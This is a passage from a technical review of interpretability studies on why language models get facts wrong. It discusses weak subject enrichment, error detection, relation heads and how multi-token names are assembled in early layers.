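| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Unassociated share of errors | 84.0% | 85.6% |

The cutoff is the average shift among correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it unless all their shifts are the same. Suppose five correct answers have shifts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Their average is 0.6, so the last two would have counted as unassociated if they had been wrong. Cheang and colleagues don't report what share of the real correct answers fall below the cutoff, so it is hard to say how unusual 84% is. The difference is probably still real, since a majority that large would be surprising among correct answers. But "unassociated" means only that the subject had less influence than it has on the average correct answer, and some of these errors may depend on it a good deal.

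The shift also depends on how confident the model was. Hiding the subject can change the output a lot when the model put nearly all its probability on one name, but less when the probability was already spread over many names. The rule therefore partly sorts errors by confidence. Using a single cutoff for all four relations may also matter, because a date usually begins with a month or a digit, which probably leaves less room for change than a parent's name does.

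### Vectors and attention in the two kinds of error

Cheang and colleagues next looked for the stage where the two kinds of error diverge. At different depths, they corrupted the subject's vectors in the MLP layers, blocked attention from the final position to the subject, and corrupted the vectors at the final position. For correct answers, the output changed most when they disturbed the early MLP layers at the subject, the attention in the middle layers, or the final position in the later layers, which matches the three-step account. Associated errors showed the same pattern, but it was weaker for unassociated errors.

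The small effect of corrupting the subject's vectors is less informative than it looks, because the researchers had already sorted the errors by how much blocking attention to the subject changed them. Anything computed at the subject's tokens can reach the output only through attention, so errors that change little when that attention is blocked should also change little when the vectors are corrupted.

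The length of the subject's vectors is a more independent measure. Cheang and colleagues averaged the Euclidean norm of the vectors over the tokens of the subject's name. In LLaMA-3, the average for associated errors was about 0.99 times the average for correct answers. For unassociated errors, the ratio was about 0.96 at the first layer and about 0.95 in layers 10 to 15. Cheang and colleagues interpret the shorter vectors as weaker activation of what the model has stored about the subject.

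A gap of 5% is small, and it is weak evidence of a difference in enrichment. Most of it is already present at the first layer, before much enrichment can happen, so it may come from the tokens themselves, as obscure people may have names made of rarer tokens. The average also covers every token of the name, while enrichment concerns the last one. Both models rescale each vector to a standard length before it reaches the attention heads, so a difference in length alone would not change their input. A shorter vector could be a side effect of weak enrichment, but the norm doesn't show whether any attributes are missing, or which ones.

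To explain the shorter vectors, the researchers looked at the MLP weights. The second matrix of an MLP layer, W₂, amplifies some directions of its input, z, much more than others. Cheang and colleagues measured how much of z lies along the most amplified directions:

r(z) = ‖ z projected onto the top directions of W₂ ‖² / ‖z‖²

If z has a squared length of 10, and 6 of that lies along the top directions, r is 0.6. For inputs of the same length, a higher r means a stronger output from the layer. In both models, r was about the same for associated errors and correct answers, but clearly lower for unassociated errors. The researchers conclude that the models had learned adequate representations of the subjects in correct answers and associated errors, but not in unassociated errors.

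This result fits weak enrichment better than the norms do, because it concerns the layers that are supposed to do the enriching. But it comes from a single layer, which the researchers chose because it had the largest drop in norm, so a difference was most likely to appear there. A strong output also isn't necessarily relevant, since an MLP layer could produce a strong output for a name without adding anything about the person's father.

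Next they measured what the attention heads bring from the subject to the final position. For each layer, this is a sum over the heads h and the tokens k of the name:

contribution = Σ A(h,k) · O_h( x_k )

A(h,k) is the weight that head h assigns to token k, and O_h(x_k) is the output that the head computes from that token's vector. In the middle layers, the contribution was large for both correct answers and associated errors, but consistently smaller for unassociated errors.

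A small contribution can have two causes. The subject's vector may hold little that the heads can use, or the heads may give it too little weight. A classifier trained only on the attention weights could tell unassociated errors from correct answers very well, which might mean that the vector holds enough information but the heads transfer too little of it. However, a head computes its weights partly from the subject's vector, so weak enrichment could lower the weights too. Cheang and colleagues did not try replacing the attention weights with those from a well-answered prompt while leaving the subject's vector unchanged, which could help separate the two causes. If the right answer then appeared, the vector must already have held it.

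They also compared the vectors at the final position across prompts. In the early layers, these vectors were nearly the same whoever the prompt was about, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means the same direction). By layer 25 of LLaMA-3, the similarity fell to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. So when the model made an unassociated error about someone's father, its vector at the final position was still much like those for prompts about other people's fathers. In these cases, the model also spread its probability over many candidate names.

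Yu and colleagues' published figures show the opposite spread, with slightly lower entropy for enrichment errors than for extraction errors. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the sorting rule itself favours low confidence for unassociated errors.

### Popularity

Unassociated errors are mostly about obscure people. Cheang and colleagues grouped the subjects by average monthly Wikipedia page views, as a rough measure of how often they appear in training data. For LLaMA-3, the shares of all answers were as follows, with the correct answers making up the remainder:

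| Subjects | Unassociated errors | Associated errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed | 94% | 1% | about 5% |
| Most viewed | 34% | 14% | about 52% |

Associated errors become more common as subjects become better known, even though errors overall become rarer. Associated errors make up about 1% of the errors for the least viewed subjects and about 29% for the most viewed. This makes sense if a model must learn something about a person before it can confuse one fact about them with another.

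It is harder to explain why unassociated errors still outnumber associated ones by more than two to one among the most viewed subjects. If all of them came from weak enrichment, the model would be loading too little about a third of these well-known people. One possible reason is that some facts about famous people are obscure. Thousands of people may read about a footballer each month, even though the name of the footballer's mother hardly ever appears in print. The vector at the footballer's name could then hold plenty of information about clubs and trophies but nothing that helps answer a question about the mother. Hiding the footballer's name would change the output little, so the error would count as unassociated even though the model had loaded plenty about the subject.

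### Detection and refusal

If unassociated errors leave a distinctive trace inside the model, a detector should be able to find them. Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested them on 200 of each. They scored each detector by AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection 1. These are the scores for LLaMA-3:

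| Information used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the last subject token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention weights from the final position to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the final position, last layer | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

In Mistral, the vector at the final position scored 0.63 for associated errors and 0.92 for unassociated ones. Checking whether a model answers consistently over repeated runs scored about 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones. When the training data mixed both kinds of error, the score for unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

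For weak enrichment, the most relevant score is the 0.91 for the vector at the last subject token, where enrichment happens. That vector indicates fairly well whether an unassociated error will follow, before the model has fully processed the relation. But page views alone score 0.87, without any access to the model. The detector may be detecting little more than whether the subject is a well-known person, and popular and obscure names differ in many ways besides how much information a model loads about them. Comparing equally popular subjects would be much more convincing.

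Cheang and colleagues argue more broadly from the low scores for associated errors that a model's internal states reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. The scores mostly support this, but 0.69 is well above chance, so the final vector contains some sign that an associated error is wrong. The title of the conference version, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026), is more cautious than the original title, and according to its subtitle, internal states "mainly" reflect recall.

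Training LLaMA-3 to decline questions showed the same difference. One experiment trained the model to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to answer 1,000 prompts it had already answered correctly. The model then refused 82% of new prompts that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. This was about the same as the 29.5% refusal rate for prompts it had previously answered correctly, so the model had apparently learned to refuse when the subject seemed unfamiliar, not when its answer was wrong. Training on associated errors instead worked badly for both kinds, with refusal rates of 33% for associated and 23.5% for unassociated errors.

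### Why the error shares differ

The 84% for LLaMA-3 is far above the 22% to 67% that Yu and colleagues found for enrichment errors in their three models. These figures measure different things. The 1% lens rule checks whether the right answer is visible in the MLP outputs at the last subject token. Hiding the name shows how much the output depends on the subject, whatever the subject's vector contains. An error can therefore fall into any of four groups:

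| | Output depends on the subject (associated) | Output depends little on it (unassociated) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer visible at the subject (extraction error) | Another attribute of the subject won | The right attribute had too little effect at the final position |
| Right answer not visible (enrichment error) | The model loaded other attributes but not this one | The model loaded little about the subject, or nothing relevant to the question |

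The simplest form of weak enrichment belongs in the bottom right. Neither study reports how many errors fall in each group, because neither applied both tests to the same errors.

Suppose both tests gave these results on the same set of errors, with 84% unassociated and, as in Pythia, 69.8% extraction errors. At least 53.8% of the errors would then have to be in both groups (84 + 69.8 − 100). In those errors, the right answer would be visible at the subject, yet the subject would have little influence on the output. Poor transfer on that scale is possible, but differences in the data and the cutoffs seem more likely to explain much of the gap between the two results.

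The two studies asked models different kinds of questions. Many of Yu and colleagues' queries have answers such as countries, cities and languages, whose tokens may rank highly in the lens for many subjects. This pushes errors towards the extraction group. Cheang and colleagues avoided questions whose answers a model could guess, and asked for relatives and birth dates that training data may rarely mention, which pushes errors towards the unassociated group. The studies also used different models, and each depends on one cutoff that nobody has varied. Neither share is therefore a reliable estimate of how common weak enrichment is in general.

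Some evidence indicates that the categories overlap. The wrong answers in Yu and colleagues' enrichment errors usually persisted despite noise in the subject's name, which suggests that they depended little on the subject. In their patching test, however, early MLP outputs at the subject promoted the wrong answer in these errors, so at least some of those answers did depend on it.

### Where the wrong answer comes from

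A model with almost no information about a subject still gives an answer, usually one of the right type. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda describe a mechanism that could explain this. They studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, mostly in Pythia-2.8B, and applied the logit lens to one component at a time to measure how much it adds directly to the score of each possible answer. For attention heads, they also separated the contribution of the subject's tokens from that of the relation's tokens.

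The relation heads, which draw mostly on the relation's tokens, have nearly the same effect whatever the subject. After "has the capital city", for example, they promote a range of cities. Each head favours some cities over others, but its preferences stay almost the same when the researchers change the country. The MLP layers at the final position have a similar effect and also don't single out the right answer. Across all the prompts, the MLP layers supplied 30% of the right answer's score and the relation heads 24%, while the subject heads supplied 18%. The other 27% came from mixed heads, which draw on both the subject and the relation. (The researchers left out some components that lowered the score.)

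This means more than half of the right answer's score came from components that would have promoted it for almost any subject. The same components also promote many wrong answers, and some of these score close to the top. After "Tom Brady plays the sport of", golf, baseball and hockey were among the six highest-scoring tokens. After "Stephen Hawking is a professor at the university of", Edinburgh, Manchester and Oxford ranked directly below Cambridge.

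If the subject contributes little, the model's general bias toward certain answers for that relation could determine its output, which would then be a typical answer. This is an inference. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda didn't observe it in errors, because they studied only prompts for which the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

A small example with invented numbers shows how it would work. Suppose the prompt says that a certain handball player "plays the sport of", and only three answers are possible. The relation heads and MLP layers add 5 to the score of football, 4.5 to basketball and 3 to handball. The subject adds nothing to football or basketball, and an amount to handball that depends on how much information about the player reaches the final position:

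| Subject's contribution to handball | Football | Basketball | Handball | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (strong) | 5 (11%) | 4.5 (7%) | 7 (82%) | Handball |
| 1 (weak) | 5 (51%) | 4.5 (31%) | 4 (19%) | Football |
| 0 (name hidden) | 5 (57%) | 4.5 (35%) | 3 (8%) | Football |

The percentages are the probabilities these scores produce. In this example, the subject has to contribute more than 2 to overcome football's advantage. A contribution of 1.5 would contain real information about the player and still lead to the wrong answer, so enrichment can be weak even when the model has loaded some information about the subject.

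With the same numbers, hiding the name changes the output by a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.46 when the contribution is strong, but only about 0.02 when it is weak, so this test would probably count "football" as an unassociated error. If the player were a footballer, the same answer would be correct but would still depend very little on the name. Some of the correct answers below Cheang and colleagues' cutoff may be lucky guesses of this kind, though their choice of relations should have kept the number low.

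In this example, the contribution could be weak because the vector at the player's name holds only a quarter of the usual information, or because the vector holds all of it but the heads carry only a quarter to the final position. Both would produce the same scores, so an unassociated error is consistent with weak enrichment but doesn't prove it.

Larger models may separate the subject and the relation less cleanly. In Pythia-6.9B, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found a relation head that promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, although it attended only to the relation's tokens. Earlier heads had apparently copied facts about the player to those positions. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject's, the head went back to promoting the same set of sports for every player. This is the closest their study comes to testing the inference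 directly, since removing the subject's information left a fixed set of answers that suited the relation.

Questions about invented people and things can test for these errors without examining a model's internals, since the model can't have stored any facts about them. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 3,000 such questions across 15 relations. The models should have declined to answer, but they often didn't. One answer placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States, and another placed the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius. Both answers are plausible and of the right type, but they have nothing to do with the subject.

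The models gave such answers much more often for some relations than for others. Lu and colleagues explain this by how simply a model represents a relation. For each one, they took real facts and fitted a single linear formula that turns the subject's vector, s, into the answer's vector, o:

o ≈ W s + b

They then tested the formula on facts they had held back. It worked well for a landmark's country and poorly for a company's chief executive. The better it worked for a relation, the more often the models answered instead of declining, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. Two larger models showed the same link, with correlations of 0.90 at 24 billion parameters and 0.58 at 123 billion.

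The formula suggests how a typical answer could arise. Because of how Lu and colleagues fitted it, it turns the average subject vector into the average answer vector. If an unfamiliar name gets a vector close to the average, the result should be close to an average answer for that relation. This is also an inference, since they did not apply the formula to the vectors of invented names.

Lu and colleagues' results are correlations between relations, and other explanations are possible. Some relations have a few very common answers, which makes guessing easy however the model represents the relations. They tried to control for this but could not fully separate the two effects. Not every unsupported answer looks typical. When asked for the chief executive of the invented company Dalete Systems, one model named Golan Vekstein, who does not seem to exist. When a relation has no common answers,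 a model may invent a name, perhaps from the sound or apparent origin of the subject's name. Such an answer would depend on the subject's name even though the model had no facts about the subject.

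## Experiments on names split into several tokens

A model may load little about a subject because it has not properly recognised the name. GPT-2 splits "Pietro Mennea" into four tokens, and the last one, "nea", could end many other names. The MLP layers at that position can't respond to the whole name until attention heads have brought in information about the other three tokens. If too little arrives, or the model combines it badly, the model may fail to load what it has stored about Mennea, even if it has stored a lot.

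Researchers use the term "detokenization" for this combining of tokens into one representation. Their experiments show fairly clearly that it happens in the early layers, and they have traced how it works for ordinary English words. There is much less evidence that its failure causes factual errors. The most direct support comes from one experiment with country names, and extending that result to ordinary errors is an inference.

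### Signs that models assemble words and names

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama-2 7B distinguishes real words from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, while keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier labelled each of the model's internal vectors according to the four most similar ones in its training data. With vectors from the last token, the classifier was close to chance in the first layers and reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. With vectors from the second-to-last token, it never got above 61%. The model's ability to distinguish words from nonwords therefore depends on having reached the end of the word.

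Another experiment split words that are normally a single token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". If the model reassembles the word, the vector at "ts" should resemble the embedding of "cats". At layer 15, the original word was the closest match in the vocabulary for more than 80% of the split words, and 93.2% matched in at least one layer. When a typo caused the split, the match rate peaked at about 40%.

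Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last token's vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. The model wrote the right word in 64% of cases when the vector came from the best layers, around 5 to 7. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no whole-word representation of these, but the test could have missed some representations because the model never received such vectors as input during training.

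Models also seem to stop representing the separate tokens of a name once they have combined them. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B to predict nearby tokens from a single vector. Given the vector at "Wars" in "Star Wars", one probe predicted the current token and another predicted the one before it. The probes worked well for most tokens, but at the last token of a subject's name, their accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers for both the current token and the earlier ones. Accuracy did not drop this way at earlier tokens of the name, such as "Star".

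Feucht and colleagues interpret this as the model overwriting the tokens with a representation of the whole name. But the probes were linear and trained on ordinary text, so information about the tokens might still be there in a form the probes couldn't detect. The experiment also used only facts that the models recalled correctly, and the researchers note that they studied only known names. We therefore don't know whether the drop is smaller when a model gets a fact wrong. If it is, the size of the drop could serve as a test for failed assembly, but the researchers' attempt to score individual sequences this way was not very accurate. Of the sequences their method picked out of Wikipedia text as units, 44.9% were multi-token words or names for Llama-2 and only about 5% for Llama-3. Many of the others were phrases or pieces of code, some of which the models may well treat as units.

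Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, followed the assembly of a name layer by layer. They took the vector at its last token and inserted it into a prompt containing a few other names with short descriptions, so that the model would describe whatever the vector represented. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", Vicuna 13B gave these descriptions:

| Layer of the vector | Description generated | What it fits |
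|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom | Wales |
| 3 | A country in Europe | Wales |
| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns or queens consort | Any Princess of Wales |
| 5 | A title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales | Any Princess of Wales |
| 6 | The first wife of Prince Charles, with her dates | Diana |

The vector seems to incorporate earlier and earlier tokens. The descriptions for "Alexander the Great" changed in a similar way, covering Great Britain and the Great Depression before Alexander himself.

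The researchers repeated this for the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, and compared the descriptions with Wikipedia's. The match improved over roughly the first five layers and then slowly declined, possibly because traces of the prompt's placeholder token interfered. Rare names scored much lower throughout. The model may have assembled these names badly, or it may have recognised them but learned nothing about the people they refer to, and the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

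Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, calculated from GPT-2's weights alone which earlier tokens each first-layer attention head favours. For the token "Jackson", one head's top matches were "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". For "iens", two heads ranked "sap" first, which gives "sapiens". Heads also favour nearby positions. Together, these results are some evidence that the first layer is set up to link the parts of common names.

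### How two tokens become one word

These studies show that assembly happens, but say little about which parts of a layer do it. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, looked for these parts in Llama-2 7B. They used 8,933 English words that its tokenizer keeps whole, and split each one artificially. Because the model can also process the intact word, there is a reference for what a successful result should look like. Their measure of success, which they call canonicity, is the cosine similarity between two vectors:

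canonicity = cos( h_split , h_whole )

Here h_split is the vector at the last token of the split word, and h_whole is the vector at the intact word. Both come from the second-to-last layer, where this similarity best predicts whether the model continues the text the same way. The most probable next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time among the fifth with the lowest.

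When the word "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts much the same continuations as for the intact word, such as "technology". It fails when the split is "advance" and "d", although this split looks more natural to a human reader. It then predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

To find out which components assemble a word, Busigin and Pinter made pairs of splits, each with one success and one failure. There were two kinds of pair:

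- In 6,409 pairs, the last token is the same. For example, "po" + "or" gives "poor" successfully (canonicity 0.91), while "err" + "or" fails to give "error" (0.48). The only difference is in the first token, and only attention can bring information about that to the last position.
- In 6,254 pairs, the first token is the same. For example, "fo" + "lder" gives "folder" (0.94), while "fo" + "od" fails to give "food" (0.51). The difference is now in the last token, so attention brings nearly the same information to that position in both runs.

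They then used activation patching. For "err" + "or", they replaced one component's output at the last token with its output from the "po" + "or" run, and measured how close the final vector came to that of the intact word "poor". The result is a share of the gap between the two runs:

gap closed = ( s_patched − s_failed ) / ( s_successful − s_failed )

Each s is the similarity to the successful member's intact word. In the shared-last-token pairs, the failed runs averaged 0.44 before patching and the successful runs averaged 0.91. Patching the attention output of layer 1 raised the failed runs' average to 0.69, which closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component. (Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so this is the model's second layer.) Patching an MLP output closed at most 28% of the gap in these pairs, at layer 2.

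When the first token was the same, patching the layer 1 attention output closed only 1% of the gap, as expected if attention carries information about the first token. Patching the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings a signal from the earlier token and the MLP layer combines it with the last token.

They also checked that the patches change what the model predicts:

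| Most probable next token matches that of the successful member's intact word | Failed split | After patching | Successful split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same last token, layer 1 attention patched | 3.5% | 27.6% | 60.4% |
| Same first token, layer 1 MLP patched | 1.9% | 26.8% | 64.0% |

Patching in the output from an unrelated word changed these figures by about a percentage point or less. The attention effect was also much stronger within words than between them. The same patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words, compared with 6.2% on the same measure for ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat".

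Most of the attention signal comes from three of the layer's heads, which together close 39% of the gap. Their outputs have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the intact word. The signal therefore contains at most a weak representation of the intact word, and the MLP layers still have to build the full one.

The patches show where the identity of each token enters the combined representation, but they don't really explain why some splits fail. A patch counts as a success if it makes the model process "err" + "or" as "poor", not if it makes the model recognise "error". Patching between two splits that both work might well give similar results, since the representation of each split would start far from the other's word. Explaining the failures would require finding out what is missing when the model processes "err" + "or", and supplying it.

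Busigin and Pinter also claim to rule out that the MLP layer looks up a stored entry for the word, as Kaplan and colleagues describe. They multiplied the layer 1 MLP output by different factors. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at zero to 0.95 at the normal strength, then declined. But this test doesn't settle the question, because they scaled the output, not the input. Even if the layer did look up an entry and add it to the residual stream, adding half of that entry would probably have a partial effect.

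### Longer words and other models

Many names have more than two tokens, so Busigin and Pinter split words into as many as six tokens and replaced the whole vector at the last position, one layer at a time. In Llama-2 7B, the vector closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two tokens, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six. The third token adds about three layers, but each further token adds less than one.

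Longer words take so few extra layers partly because the middle tokens pass information along. When the researchers corrupted the vectors at all the middle positions, canonicity at the last token dropped by up to 9% for three-token words and 21% for five-token words. Distance from the last token also matters. When two three-token splits differed only in the middle token, the last position needed three layers, compared with five when they differed in the first.

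The same two steps appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, which had between 410 million and 7.1 billion parameters. How many layers the steps took varied a lot, however. This table gives the first layer, counted from zero, at which the vector at the last token closed at least 80% of the gap:

| Model | How it encodes position | Layers | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
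|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-2 7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | Rotary | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 1B | Rotary | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
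| GPT-2 Large | Learned | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Rotary encoding makes the attention between two tokens depend on how far apart they are. ALiBi lowers attention in proportion to distance. Learned encoding adds a vector for each absolute position in the text. Busigin and Pinter suggest that heads in the rotary models can easily pick out the previous token, while the learned-position models first have to compute which token that is. They haven't tested this explanation, and twelve models is a small sample. A comparison between GPT-J and GPT-Neo supports the explanation somewhat. Both were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, and GPT-J needs one layer where GPT-Neo needs five, although GPT-J is also larger.

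Geva and colleagues worked out much of the three-step account of recall on GPT-2 XL, so the slow assembly in this model matters for that account. If names behave like split words, a four-token name such as Pietro Mennea wouldn't be complete until about layer 17 of 48, so when they removed attention outputs from ten layers, they may have left part of the assembly intact. This depth also suggests that assembly and enrichment overlap. A model could begin to load facts that fit part of a name before it has assembled the whole name.

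### Predicting failure from an early layer

If assembly is mostly complete after a few layers, it should already be possible to tell from the vector at that point whether it worked. To test this, Busigin and Pinter built a simple probe from the splits in the top and bottom fifths for canonicity. They averaged the early-layer vectors in each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction pointing from failure towards success. The further a new vector lies along this direction, the more likely the split is to succeed, according to the probe.

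In Llama-2 7B at layer 2, the probe distinguished successful splits from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A probe built from isolated words still scored 0.91 on different words in sentences. Across the twelve models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

These scores are high partly because the researchers left out the middle 60% of splits, which are the hardest to classify. For a question about a person, the probe would also need to work on names that have no intact form. Nobody can compute canonicity for those names, so nobody can directly check the probe's predictions on them.

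The measure is also limited for studying factual recall because, by the second-to-last layer, a vector mostly reflects what the model expects to come next. Completing "Pietro Mennea was born in" depends on whether attention heads can draw his birthplace from the vector at "nea" in the middle and upper layers, and hardly at all on what the model expected directly after "nea". Two vectors could lead to similar next tokens and still hold different facts, or the reverse.

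### Regenerating a name from its last token

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, studied real names of people, places and organisations from news articles, including names that tokenizers always split. The Pythia tokenizer splits 87% of these names into two or more tokens, and the median name has three. They took the vector at a name's last token and gave it to the model as input, together with one extra vector trained to prompt the model to write out the name. The model received none of the original text.

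The best models, Pythia 6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3, reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. When the researchers replaced the names with random three-token sequences from the same articles and trained a new prompting vector, Phi-2 reproduced 9%. The last token's vector evidently retains the earlier tokens of a name better than those of a random sequence.

The model can get some of the 65% right without combining tokens. When Morand and colleagues used the last token's embedding, before any layer had processed it, the model got 33% of the names right. Some of these names are single tokens, and in other cases the last token is probably enough to identify the name, as "York" might be for "New York". The layers therefore raised the success rate from about a third to about two thirds, which is a large gain but smaller than the comparison with random sequences implies.

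Adding the original sentence raised Phi-2's success rate to 93%, because the model could copy the name from the text. So a model often doesn't store all of a name's tokens in the representation of the last one. It may not need to in a normal prompt, since later positions can attend to the earlier tokens directly.

Failures were often close to the right name. "Guenther Huber" became "Peter Huber", the Italian footballer "Roberto Mancini" became "Carlo Mazzone", an Italian football manager, and "Kim Pan Keun" became another Korean name, "Lee Dong-kook". In such cases the vector seems to indicate roughly what kind of person the name refers to, but not which one. Attention heads extracting a birthplace from such a vector might well produce a plausible place in the right country. Other answers were counted as failures even though they were correct, such as "Yangon" for "Rangoon", which is the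 same city.

Morand and colleagues also grouped the names by length and by how often they occur in the Pile, the Pythia models' training text. Frequency mattered more than the number of tokens. Frequent names tend to have fewer tokens because tokenizers tend to keep frequent strings whole, but long, frequent names were easier to regenerate than short, rare ones. So splitting a name into many tokens doesn't by itself mean that the model assembles it badly.

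A name that is easier to regenerate doesn't necessarily come with more facts about its subject. The model could write out a name more easily from the average of all its tokens' vectors than from the last token's vector alone. But when the researchers trained a linear formula to get from a landmark to its country, the averages worked worse than the last token. Its vector holds less about how to spell the name and more about the thing the name refers to, which fits subject enrichment. A failure to regenerate a name is therefore weak evidence of missing facts.

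### Does failed assembly cause wrong facts?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Kaplan and colleagues asked Llama-2 7B for the capitals of countries. They chose countries whose names are a single token and split each name into two tokens. At the last token, they used the lens to find MLP outputs that matched the country's name and set those outputs to zero. Such matches occurred in about 5% of layers. As a control, they removed the same number of MLP outputs at random.

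| Condition | Capitals recalled |
|---|---|
| Country name intact | 95% |
| Country name split | 88% |
| Split, random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, MLP outputs matching the name removed | 41% |

The drop to 41% is much larger than the one caused by random removal, so these few MLP outputs matter for recalling the capital. The same kind of intervention also disrupts the assembly of words. In a related test on words such as "eat" + "ing", the lens could recover 85% of the words before the matching outputs were removed and 18% after, while random removal had little effect.

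But the outputs that represent a country's name may also hold facts about it. An output that promotes "France" may well promote "Paris" too, so removing it could delete the capital directly, even if the model still recognised the country. The random control doesn't rule this out, because most random outputs probably contain neither the name nor facts about the country. A better control would remove outputs that promote the capital but not the country, and compare the damage.

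The smaller drop, from 95% to 88%, may be more informative. The researchers removed nothing in these two conditions, so the model had the same stored facts and the same question, and only the tokens differed. Splitting a name can therefore make a model fail to recall a fact it has stored. But the effect is small, and with only about 200 countries, it probably represents a dozen or so wrong answers. Kaplan and colleagues didn't examine those answers separately to see whether the country had failed to become readable at the last token.

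It's also unclear how well results from artificial splits apply to ordinary names. A tokenizer normally splits a given name the same way every time, so a model trained on many texts about Mennea has often processed those same four tokens. It has rarely had to combine "advance" and "d" into "advanced", because its tokenizer keeps that word whole. Artificial splits may therefore make assembly look more fragile than it is for well-known names. The comparison may be more realistic for obscure names, since the model has seldom processed their tokens together, but it has also had few chances to learn facts about them. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that their results don't show whether the same mechanism handles words and names that a tokenizer always splits.

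Studies of ordinary questions give mixed results. In *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) compared the questions that four models answered correctly and incorrectly. On a set of geography questions, the wrongly answered ones contained significantly more split words for Phi, Mistral and Qwen, but significantly fewer for Llama. The researchers describe bad tokenization as a weak cause of errors and claim only a correlation. That correlation could come from obscurity, because rare place names are more likely to be split and less likely to appear in training text.

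Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found nearly the opposite pattern for Arabic place names. Three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, did worst on single-token names and improved as the number of tokens rose. The problem was greatest for names that are also ordinary words, such as a village name that also means "proposed". If such a name is a single token, it has the same embedding in both senses, and the model has to use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart. The problem largely disappeared when the same places were tested in English, where their names have no second meaning.

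The results of this study show that a model can fail to recognise a name even when it is a single token. A name with several tokens may be easier to recognise if the combination is distinctive, and an ambiguous name may be hard however few tokens it has. The models had to find names in a given text, not recall facts about the places, so the results don't show that the names lead to factual errors.

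Failed assembly might also cause errors in which the model loads the wrong information rather than too little. At layer 5, the vector for Diana would have fitted any wife of a Prince of Wales. A model that never got past that stage could load many facts about the title, or about someone else who held it. The right answer would be missing from the vector, so the 1% rule would probably classify the result as an enrichment error. But the output would depend on the part of the name that the model had recognised, so it could still change a lot when the name was hidden. In that case, Cheang and colleagues' test would classify it as an associated error.

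One could use artificially split names to test whether poor assembly of a name leads to a wrong fact. Suppose a model gives the right capital when a country's name is intact and the wrong one when the name is split. An experimenter could take the intact name's vector from an early layer where the lens shows the country but not yet the capital, and copy it to the last token of the split name. If the model then gave the right capital, failed assembly would be the likely cause of that error. Names that a tokenizer always splits have no intact version to copy a vector from, so for them the link between poor assembly and a wrong fact remains an inference.

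## How several layers together load one attribute

After a model has combined the tokens of a name at its last token, it still has to load facts about the person or thing named. Experiments on correct answers suggest that several layers build on each other to load one fact, and that later positions in the prompt can do part of the loading. If a single layer loaded the fact, weak enrichment would simply mean that this layer responded too weakly to the name. With several layers and positions involved, loading could fail in many more places.

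### Looking up an athlete's sport

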